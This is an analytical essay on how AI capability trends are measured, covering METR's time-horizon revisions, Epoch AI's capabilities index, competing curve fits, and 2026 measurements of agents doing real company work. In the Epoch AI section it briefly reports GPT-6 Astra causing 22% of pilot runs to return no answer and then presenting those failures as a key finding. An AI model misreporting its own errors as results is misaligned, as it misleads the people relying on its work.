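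With either set of tasks, the doubling time gets shorter as the starting date gets later. Progress may have sped up, but each later start also leaves fewer models to fit the trend to. The 131-day figure has an interval of 107 to 161 days, and METR published no interval for the 89-day figure.

The choice of starting date, like any error in the doubling time, matters more the further ahead the trend is extended. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a revised time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. Extending the three trends from there gives about 7, 9 and 11 hours after three months, and 19, 37 and 93 hours after a year. All three doubling times come from the same organisation, the same month and largely the same data.

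### How the choice of tasks changes the trend

The revision is a useful natural experiment, because the models stayed the same while the tasks changed.

| Model | Old time horizon | New time horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
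| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Older models had shorter measured time horizons on the new tasks than on the old ones, while newer models had longer ones, which makes the trend steeper. GPT-5's time horizon was 16 times that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on the old tasks and 59 times on the new ones, though neither model had changed. The two models came out 21 months apart, so the old tasks imply a doubling every 5.2 months and the new tasks imply one every 3.6 months.

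METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and calls the change in trend a natural result of adding tasks without a rigid rule for choosing them. It considers the new set an improvement and notes that the new doubling times lie within the old confidence intervals. METR acknowledges that this is less reassuring than it sounds, because those intervals show how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two sets overlap heavily. The new estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 lies just outside the old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes.

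METR had changed its testing software at the same time, which could also have affected the scores. On the old tasks, switching the software alone lowered GPT-4o's score from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 minutes to 164. But most of the differences were well within random variation, and three models that METR ran on the new tasks with both the old and new software scored almost the same. METR concludes that the change of tasks and random variation explain most of the changes in scores.

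Errors in the human times seem to matter less for the trend. METR treats those times as exactly known. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for their uncertainty, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts, which METR ignores, raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

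The arithmetic explains why. If every human time is wrong by the same factor c, then

log2(c · t) = log2(c) + log2(t),

so the whole line moves up or down on a logarithmic chart and keeps its slope. An error can change the doubling time only if it grows or shrinks with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler names one such possibility that METR's public data can't rule out: METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people. In that case the long tasks are harder than their times suggest, and the trend is off by an unknown amount.

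### Running out of long tasks

Task length has no maximum, but measuring AI by it still requires tasks at the upper end of the scale. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the enlarged set was nearly saturated within weeks of its release. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks had usable times from people who completed them successfully, and the times for the other 26 were estimates.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. The top of the interval is more than 12 times the bottom, a gap of about 3.6 doublings, which would take nearly 11 months even at the fastest of METR's three rates.

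METR has to find the task length at which an AI fails half the time, but a strong AI no longer fails that often on anything in the set. Suppose it completes 70% of 16-hour tasks and the set contains nothing much longer. With the slope worked out above for GPT-5, 0.565, the curve would cross 50% at about 45 hours. With a slope of 0.4, it would cross at about 69 hours. The estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve because there are no data near the crossing point.

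Small choices in the analysis begin to matter for the same reason. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. Correcting the mistake cut the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed those of earlier models less.

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. Later points on the chart therefore can't be treated as precise.

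### The November 2026 update

METR published an extended version on 20 November 2026. It adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set, as well as more open-ended ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that abilities relevant to the research and development (R&D) of better AI are becoming more difficult to measure.

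*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a figure from the news site The Information that the length of task frontier models can complete now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Both figures are rounded and come from the press, so they suit a rough comparison better than a forecast. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, or tenfold growth a year. That is between the doubling times METR found in January, which were 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

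The level is plausible too. A 40-hour week is about 3.5 doublings above GPT-5's revised 214 minutes. GPT-6 Astra was in use by September 2026, about 13 months after GPT-5, which means one doubling every 3.7 months. The close agreement may be partly luck, because the two measurements come from different sets of tasks, and the January revision showed how much that can matter.

The original estimate of the doubling time, from March 2025, was seven months for models since 2019. Some press coverage instead compares the new rate with an "original" doubling time of four months, which makes it look as if almost nothing has changed since then. Four months matches the later estimate for models since 2023. The headline figures of 2025 and 2026 therefore differ partly because they use different starting dates.

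Models did much worse on the open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing good tests is a large part of METR's own work, so its researchers were well placed to judge the designs, though perhaps also strict.

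The usual explanation is that developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for getting things right. Rewarding success is easy when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but hard when success is vague or takes a long time to become clear, as when a researcher picks a new direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

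These results limit what the 3.6-month figure describes, but they don't show that judgement is improving slowly. When no design is useful, the score is zero, and nobody can calculate a growth rate from zero. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 also started near zero before they rose sharply. To find a trend in judgement, METR will need to test several generations of models on the same tasks, using tasks on which models sometimes succeed.

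### Are equal doublings equal steps?

On METR's chart, going from 3 minutes to 30 covers the same distance as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold increases. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, used METR's 228 tasks and the results of 26 AIs to test whether such increases represent equal amounts of progress.

METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve f that can rise quickly in some places and slowly in others:

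ln( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β · f(log2 t).

All the AIs share the same β and f, but each has its own α, which measures its ability. The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task in METR's set is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 3-minute one. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

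To check that the flat stretch was not an accident of fitting, they divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted the curve to four groups at a time and predicted the results in the remaining group. Their method beat a version of METR's on all twelve scores they used. Much of the gain came from AIs with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, where the flat stretch matters most. For some of these AIs, the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

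This mostly doesn't change METR's steady trend. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the ability α of each AI without converting it to minutes. After they rescaled it to fit on the same chart, the points were almost identical to METR's. The straight-line formula had apparently been measuring ability quite well but converting it to minutes less well. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and their models don't use release dates.

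Their result does change what the growth means. Ability on this scale is measured in log-odds, and steady exponential growth in the time horizon means adding the same amount of log-odds in each period. With GPT-5's slope, one doubling of the time horizon multiplies the odds of success on any given task by about 1.76. An AI with a 20% chance on some task would have a 31% chance after one doubling, 44% after two and 58% after three, by which point its time horizon would have grown eightfold. The same test results can look like explosive growth or steady improvement, depending on which scale is used.

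Which description is better depends on whether human time is the natural unit. The case for it is stronger than for most units, because employers pay for people's time, and an AI that can do a task that takes a person a week is plainly worth more than one limited to tasks that take an hour. But human time measures how long a task AI can attempt with an even chance of success, while the odds measure how reliably it does a fixed task. A company that wants the same task done correctly every day will notice gains in reliability more than gains in task length.

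The relation between human time and difficulty may also change as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian's data stop at about 30 hours, and they see no reason why the straight line should continue beyond that. If the line flattens again among tasks that take a week or a month, time horizons will grow quickly there with little gain in ability. If it steepens, the doubling time will lengthen even if AI keeps improving at the same rate.

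## Combined indices and statistical tests of the trend's shape

METR compares models by giving them all the same tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, instead combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model. Some of the scores come from Epoch AI's own test runs and others from developers and public leaderboards.

The scores have many gaps, because developers rarely run a new model on an old, saturated test, or an old model on a test it would fail completely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, used 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

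### Linking tests that few models share

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Each model gets an ability C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a steepness α, which sets how quickly scores rise with ability. A logistic curve links them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI illustrates steepness with two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4). The steepness is 0.08 for WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles.

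| Ability (ECI) | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Suppose one model has taken only WeirdML and scored 39%, while another has taken only ARC-AGI and scored 72%. Solving the formula for ability gives

C = D + ln( p / (1 − p) ) / α,

which is 145.4 − 5.6 = 139.8 for the WeirdML model and 145.4 + 4.5 = 149.9 for the ARC-AGI model. They are about ten points apart even though they have no test in common. (In practice Epoch AI requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% before it rates a model.)

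This calculation takes the difficulties and steepnesses as known, but Epoch AI has to estimate them together with the abilities, by searching for the values that best reproduce all the scores. Scores from models that took both tests make it possible to put the two tests on a common scale. Epoch AI doesn't use release dates in this estimate, so any straight-line rise in ECI over time is a finding rather than an assumption.

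The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Adding ten to every ability and difficulty leaves all the expected scores unchanged, and so does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every steepness. Ho and colleagues' original scale put GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but calling GPT-5 15% more capable on that basis would be meaningless.

A single number also can't show specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark, and worse on one that uses images, than their overall ability predicted, while some of Google's models showed the reverse. Still, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained about 81% of the variation on average, which is good for such a simple formula.

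### The frontier's pace before and after 2024

Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the ECI frontier from December 2021 to December 2025. The fit was best when the lines met at 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by about 8 points a year before that date and about 15 points a year after it.

| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pace before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
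| Pace after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

The change of slope is fairly well supported. When Epoch AI randomly resampled the data 2,000 times, the bent line scored better than a single straight one in 80% to 90% of the samples, depending on how heavily the scoring rule penalised extra parameters. But the analysis rests on 17 frontier models, and it didn't compare the bent line with a smooth curve.

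The estimate of the earlier pace is the less certain of the two because few benchmark scores survive from before 2023, and Epoch AI advises caution with its estimates for those years. The interval for Megatron-Turing NLG, a Microsoft and Nvidia model from January 2022, runs from 94 to 127 points, wider than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Epoch AI reports that leaving out these early models doesn't substantially change its conclusions.

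GPT-4 is another reason the earlier period looks slow, because a trend that begins with an unusually strong model looks flat at first. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and no later model has led for much more than three months.

Epoch AI repeated the analysis with data from 1 September 2026, this time leaving out everything before 2023 and fitting one line to reasoning models and another to the rest. The frontier for reasoning models rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the others. When the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024, their line was 4.7 points above the other, or about nine months of progress at the slower pace.

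This jump probably explains why the connected lines bend in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out. Connected lines can't jump, so they have to bend early to reach the higher level. If we extend the reasoning line backwards, it crosses the other line in early February 2024. The April date is therefore poor evidence that something happened in April.

### The same models on two scales

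ECI has risen in straight lines while METR's time horizon has risen exponentially, though both cover largely the same models. When Epoch AI launched ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so ECI behaves like the logarithm of the time horizon.

By this rule of thumb, the time horizon doubles every 7.2 months if ECI rises 8.3 points a year, and every 3.9 months if it rises 15.5 points a year. METR estimated a doubling time of seven months for models since 2019 and a little over four months for models since 2023. The agreement is reassuring, but it isn't independent evidence, because the rule comes from comparing ECI with METR's results.

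The choice of scale changes what we would say about a single release. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 ten weeks later. On METR's scale the time horizon went from about 5 hours to about 12 hours. Measured in hours, that step is larger than all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. On ECI the same step is 5 points, compared with 24 from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. Few people who used both models would have called the newer one a greater advance than everything before it, which counts against treating hours as units of ability. (The 12-hour figure is also very uncertain.)

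Epoch AI says that its scale is linear, so that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. But the benchmark scores can't establish this. Replace each ability C with A = e^C and each difficulty D with B = e^D. The formula becomes

expected score = A^α / (A^α + B^α),

and it predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark. If C rises in a straight line, A rises exponentially. No quantity of test results could favour one over the other, because they fit every result equally well.

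Earthquakes have a similar pair of scales, magnitude and energy. Each step of magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so if magnitudes rose steadily from one earthquake to the next, the energy released would grow exponentially. Seismologists can say which scale suits a given purpose because energy is a physical quantity. Nobody has found an equivalent for ability. Human working time is the best candidate so far, but people also fail at long and difficult tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore argues for comparing AI with how reliably people complete tasks of each length, instead of with a fixed 50% success rate. This would produce yet another curve from the same models.

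### What survives a change of scale

Some claims don't depend on the scale. The order of the models is one, since any sensible scale puts GPT-5 above GPT-4. A sudden change of slope is another. Suppose x is ability on one scale and y = f(x) is ability on another, where f is smooth and increasing. Then

dy/dt = f′(x) · dx/dt.

Converting a score x to another smooth scale f(x) multiplies its slope by f′(x). Since x has the same value immediately before and after a sudden break, f′(x) cancels when we divide the new slope by the old one. If the pace doubles overnight on one smooth scale, it therefore doubles on all of them. Changing the scale can remove a gradual bend, however, because a suitable f can straighten any smooth, steadily rising curve.

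This makes the 2024 change more informative than the straightness of the lines before and after it. The data can't show how sudden the change was, though. The interval for the date of ECI's break covers 17 months, and the break Epoch AI found in METR's series, a 40% acceleration, came in October 2024, half a year after ECI's.

The apparent acceleration may also come from a change in the tests rather than in the pace of improvement. METR's shortest tasks come from a collection of 66 small software actions, and most of its longer ones come from separate collections. If success on the longer tasks responds more sharply to ability, models improving at a constant rate will appear to speed up as they move from one collection to the next. ECI could have a similar problem, because many of the harder benchmarks in mathematics and coding appeared at about the same time as reasoning models. ECI's formula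 gives each benchmark its own steepness but assumes that all of them follow the same S-shape.

The tests alone were not responsible, though, because reasoning models gained more on these benchmarks than other models released around the same time. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from December 2024, scores 142.7 on ECI, while GPT-4.5, released two months later without reasoning training, scores 137.6. It is harder to tell how much better reasoning models were at other tasks, because newer benchmarks contain so much of the mathematics and coding at which they excel.

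### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026 Epoch AI compared possible shapes of the trend by how well they predicted data that the fitting procedure had not yet seen. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used four measures:

- ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022.
- The logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, from the revised task set.
- A mathematics index that Epoch AI built from several benchmarks, including FrontierMath, with a formula like ECI's.
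- A similar index built from WeirdML alone.

For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight curves, listed from slowest to fastest growth. In the formulas, y is the measure, t is time in years, and the other letters are constants to estimate.

| Curve | Formula | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | The same gain every year |
| Reasoning split | two separate lines | Reasoning models may start higher and climb at their own pace |
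| Line with an optional break | one or two segments | The data decide whether and when the pace changed |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t0)^p | Acceleration set by the power p |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | Gains that multiply |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t0 − t) | Infinite ability at a fixed date |

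These names are easy to misread for the time horizon because Epoch AI had already taken its logarithm. A single line means the time horizon grows exponentially. The "exponential" curve means the logarithm itself grows exponentially, which is much faster.

Epoch AI back-tested the curves. For ECI, it fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and compared the curve's forecasts with all later data. It then added one more observation, refitted the curves and repeated the comparison until the data ran out. The initial cutoffs for the other measures were January 2024 for the time horizon, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML.

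Epoch AI scored the forecasts by their root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared miss. Misses of 1, 2 and 4 points give 2.6, slightly more than their ordinary average of 2.3, because large misses count for more. Epoch AI calculated this error for the next observation alone and for all observations within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months of the cut-off. It chose in advance to use the six-month window as the main test, as a compromise between forecasting meaningfully far ahead and having enough later data to check the forecasts.

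It also prepared the data in four ways. One used only models that set a record when they came out, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two converted the records into daily values, so that periods with many releases wouldn't count for more than periods with few. The main conclusions held in all four.

ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index gave strong evidence that progress had sped up since 2023 rather than followed a single line. Across the three, describing reasoning models and other models with separate trends worked best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, a single line worked best, with no sign of acceleration.

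Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML differs because its conditions are restrictive. A model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers haven't concentrated their recent training on that kind of work. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the statistical test might have missed a real change.

The three accelerating measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning therefore works well. They also overlap. FrontierMath contributes to both ECI and the mathematics index, so three measures speeding up together is weaker evidence than three unrelated ones would be. (WeirdML is part of ECI too, which makes its steady line a little more surprising.)

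The best-performing curve in the ECI back-test benefits from some hindsight. It has a separate line for reasoning models, none of which had been released by June 2024, when the back-test begins. The split is a good description of what happened, but a forecaster at the time would have needed to know that a new kind of model was coming and how much faster it would improve.

### Many shapes fit almost equally well

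Epoch AI doesn't claim to have identified the true curve. To test each top-ranked curve, it removed single observations, or a tenth of the daily data at a time, and checked whether a different curve then ranked first. On each of the three accelerating measures, several of the faster curves also did well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

Other analyses of METR's data also could not clearly determine the trend's shape. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four shapes to the task results, including one that levels off, and found that all four matched the existing data equally well but gave very different forecasts. The time horizon reaches 125 years of human work between mid-2031 and late 2033 if its logarithm follows a straight line, and between mid-2028 and early 2032 if its logarithm follows a quadratic. In a forum comment, Korenblit reported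 that a line with one break, in early 2024, fit METR's data better than a straight line, but described the advantage as "a lean, not a clear win".

Some of this uncertainty is present even at the start of a forecast. Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis includes a 90% prediction interval for the next model to take the lead on ECI. The last model in the fit was Claude Fable 5, from 9 June 2026.

| Date | Lead time | Trend | 90% prediction interval | Width |
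|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2026 | none | 162.0 | 158.9 to 166.9 | 8.0 points |
| 10 September 2026 | 3 months | 165.6 | 162.2 to 171.2 | 8.9 points |
| 10 December 2026 | 6 months | 169.1 | 165.5 to 175.4 | 9.9 points |

At 14 points a year, eight points is nearly seven months of progress. The interval is already that wide on the day of the last observation, and it widens by only about a quarter over the next six months. But Epoch AI calculated these intervals assuming that the straight line continues, so they don't allow for the kind of change that happened in 2024, when they would have been too narrow.

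By mid-August 2026, no model in the data had overtaken Claude Fable 5, and the frontier had fallen two points below its trend. That gap was still within the interval, so it was too early to conclude that progress had slowed.

### The case for an S-curve

None of Epoch AI's eight curves levels off. In February 2026, Ge and colleagues argued that the trend would eventually level off. They fitted a logistic curve to the 15 models that METR had classed as frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and put its midpoint, after which growth slows, at 6 June 2025.

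They got a different result from METR partly because they fitted the time horizon in minutes, whereas METR fitted its logarithm. Fitting in minutes gives far more weight to recent models. A 20% error is 32 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a time horizon of 162 minutes, but only about one minute for the first GPT-4, which had a time horizon of 5.4 minutes. The fit squares these errors, so the newer model's error counts about 900 times as much, whereas on a logarithmic scale the two would count equally. The handful of models released in 2025 therefore largely determined the shape of the curve.

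The logistic curve fits much better when errors are measured in minutes, with a typical error of about 5 minutes, against 18 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair, because METR had not tried to minimise errors in minutes and both figures come from the same data used to fit the curves.

The measurement errors are a reason to fit the trend to the logarithm of METR's time horizons rather than to the horizons in minutes. METR's 95% interval was 2.5 to 9.7 minutes for the first GPT-4 and 67 to 271 minutes for GPT-5, so each extends about a factor of two in either direction. Because the errors are proportional, a fit in minutes gives too much weight to the longest horizons, which have the largest errors in minutes.

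Ge and colleagues also offer an explanation for why progress might flatten. They divide the time horizon h into a base ability b, which comes from larger models and more data, and a reasoning ability r:

h = γ1 · b · (1 + γ2 · r).

Both b and r follow logistic curves over time, and γ1 and γ2 are constants. For a model without reasoning training, r is zero. In the fit, base ability passed its midpoint on 21 November 2024, shortly after the first reasoning models appeared, and reasoning was projected to pass its midpoint on 6 June 2026. On this account, gains in reasoning sustained the overall trend while growth in base ability slowed, and the trend would level off soon after June 2026 without another breakthrough of similar size.

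This is a reasonable account of how technologies succeed each other, and it agrees with Epoch AI that reasoning models mattered a great deal. Its weak point is the mathematics that Ge and colleagues offer in support. They prove that a product of evenly spaced logistic curves first grows exponentially, then more slowly as each component flattens, and finally stops. But on a logarithmic chart, the slope of a product is the sum of its components' slopes, and the slope of a logistic curve only falls. A plain product therefore can't reproduce METR's series, which got steeper after 2023. The fitted model can get steeper only because of the "1 +" in its formula, which allows reasoning to enter as something new.

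### Why early data cannot fix a ceiling

METR's answer to S-curves is that early data can't determine where they level off, and the formula for the logistic curve shows why. Well before the midpoint m,

K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))) ≈ K · e^(−rm) · e^(rt).

In the approximation for the early part of a logistic curve, the ceiling K and the midpoint m appear only in the product K · e^(−rm), where r is the growth rate. If the ceiling doubles and the midpoint moves later by one doubling time, the product stays the same. With a doubling time of seven months, a ceiling of 200 minutes and a midpoint in June 2025 give nearly the same early curve as 400 minutes and January 2026, or 800 minutes and August 2026.

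A logistic curve separates from an exponential only as its midpoint gets close. Four doubling times before the midpoint, it is 6% below the exponential it started from. It is 20% below two doubling times before the midpoint and 50% below at the midpoint. Since METR's measurements are uncertain by about a factor of two, errors in a few points near the end can easily produce a false midpoint or obscure a real one.

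Ge and colleagues would accept much of this, since their stated aim is to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are. But the argument also applies to their own midpoint. They later presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICML under a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, which claims more than their evidence supported.

### What later measurements did to the curve

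A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. At the fitted curve's midpoint in June 2025, the frontier stood at about 100 minutes, between o3's 91 minutes in April and Grok 4's 110 in July. The curve's ceiling must therefore be about 200 minutes.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Relative to a 200-minute ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 162 minutes | 0.8 |
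| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 289 minutes | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | about 12 hours | 3.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | in use by September 2026 | about 40 hours | 12 |

Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in Ge and colleagues' data, and its estimated time horizon was already above the curve's ceiling. This result was inconclusive because METR (2026) gave it an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which extends below the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 is stronger evidence against the curve because its interval starts at 5.3 hours. METR measured it on the revised tasks, which had raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55%, but dividing the lower limit by 1.55 still gives 3.4 hours, just above the ceiling. GPT-6 Astra's figure is a rounded one from the press, but it would have to be about 12 times too high to be consistent with the curve.

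The two-component model levels off later. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, when a seven-month doubling time from GPT-5's original 137 minutes gives a time horizon of about seven hours. Reasoning was about halfway to its ceiling, so further progress in it could at most double this, and base ability had only limited room to grow. By this rough estimate, the model levels off at around 15 to 20 hours, well below a work week. Both this forecast and the seven-month exponential were too low because they didn't account for how much the pace increased after 2024.

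Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists the S-curve among several forecasts that expected a trend to flatten just as the forecasters were looking at it, alongside years of official projections for solar power. (A sigmoid is an S-curve.) The essay accepts that every exponential ends eventually but objects to assuming that it ends now. For someone who knows nothing about the causes, it recommends Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted already. One version of the rule puts the chance that a trend of a years continues for another s years at

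a / (a + s).

The essay dates the trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old, and calculates a 22% chance that it ends within two more. But the essay also says that the count should start from the last time the trend changed shape. If that was September 2024, the trend was about two and a quarter years old in December 2026, and the same formula gives a 47% chance of another change within two years, which could be a slowdown or another acceleration.

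## Observations of AI at work inside companies

The time horizon and the ECI are calculated from results on test tasks, most of which a program can score. In autumn 2026, some AI companies began publishing how often their agents succeed at the tasks employees give them. These records cover less than a year, and each company chose what to count, but they are the best check so far on whether the measured trend appears in real work.

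### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) gives the most detailed figures. In March, OpenAI's agents completed unaided about 23% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In October, they completed 46%.

By September, OpenAI was measuring success with an AI classifier, according to its post that month under the same main title. The classifier reviewed researchers' sessions with their agents and judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the uncertain cases. The human completion times are estimates, whereas METR times people on most of its tasks.

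Success varied widely by kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of tasks involving inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. The odds of success were 11 times as high for monitoring as for inference code, while the improvement since March had raised the overall odds less than threefold.

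With differences this large, the average depends heavily on the mix of tasks. If researchers gave agents only these two kinds of task, moving ten percentage points of the work from inference code to monitoring would raise the average by more than five points, even if the agents hadn't improved. Such a shift may have happened, because OpenAI listed monitoring among the uses that had grown notably since January. But researchers also began to hand over more ambitious work, which would lower the average. The published figures don't show which effect was larger.

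Agents also needed a lot of help on longer tasks. In the six months before the September post, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The same post announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim is compatible with the amount of help agents needed only because the definition doesn't limit how much direction people can give.

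Spending rose much faster than success. The median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 by the November post. Some of the improvement may therefore come from running agents more, not only from better models.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI ran a smaller but stricter test of AI on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) chose tasks that employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They graded the models' work by the standards they would apply to a colleague. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

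Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every one of these results if a person had submitted it. A score of 65% doesn't mean AI can do 65% of the job, because the models may mostly have met the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

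*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models, and again none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Their work differed clearly in quality even though their ECI scores are roughly equal. If the two rounds are comparable, the score of Anthropic's best model rose by 17 points in a few weeks, while that of OpenAI's best model did not change.

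No model met the standard partly because of how Epoch AI chooses its tasks. If a test drops each task once AI masters it, the number of mastered tasks in the test will stay at zero. Epoch AI had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and its staff now partly automate that step.

### Naam's gap between tests and work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap between tests and real work. He used OpenAI's figures and comparable ones from the model card in which Google describes Gemini 4 Argon. From each set of figures, he estimated an 80% time horizon for real work, then compared it with three time horizons based on tests and forecasts. One of the three comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

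| Source of the 80% time horizon | Compared with real work at OpenAI | Compared with real work at Google |
|---|---|---|
| ECI scores of matched models | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times | 114 times |
| ECI frontier on 1 September 2026 (26.7 hours) | 133 times | 177 times |

The last row also gives the lengths for real work, which are about 12 minutes for OpenAI (26.7 hours divided by 133) and about 9 minutes for Google (26.7 hours divided by 177). The matched figures are the fairest comparison, because the frontier figure compares the best model from any company with the work done at one company. If the factor of 33 is based on the same 12 minutes, OpenAI's models reach about six and a half hours in tests.

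Naam also argues that the gap is widening. OpenAI's 80% time horizon for real work grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or extensions of METR's chart predict. He lists three objections to his argument: ECI may be the wrong index, Anthropic may be far ahead, and some tasks may be impossible.

The choice of index probably can't explain the gap. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, 5 ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or 25 points, slightly more than the distance from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. A more direct estimate also agrees with Naam's. GPT-6 Astra's 50% time horizon is about 40 hours. If the ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons is the same as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon is about seven hours.

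Anthropic may well be ahead in real work, as Epoch AI's November results suggest, and Naam had little data from the company because it publishes less than OpenAI. But he compared OpenAI's and Google's models with test results for those same models, so the gap he found would remain even if Anthropic's agents were excellent.

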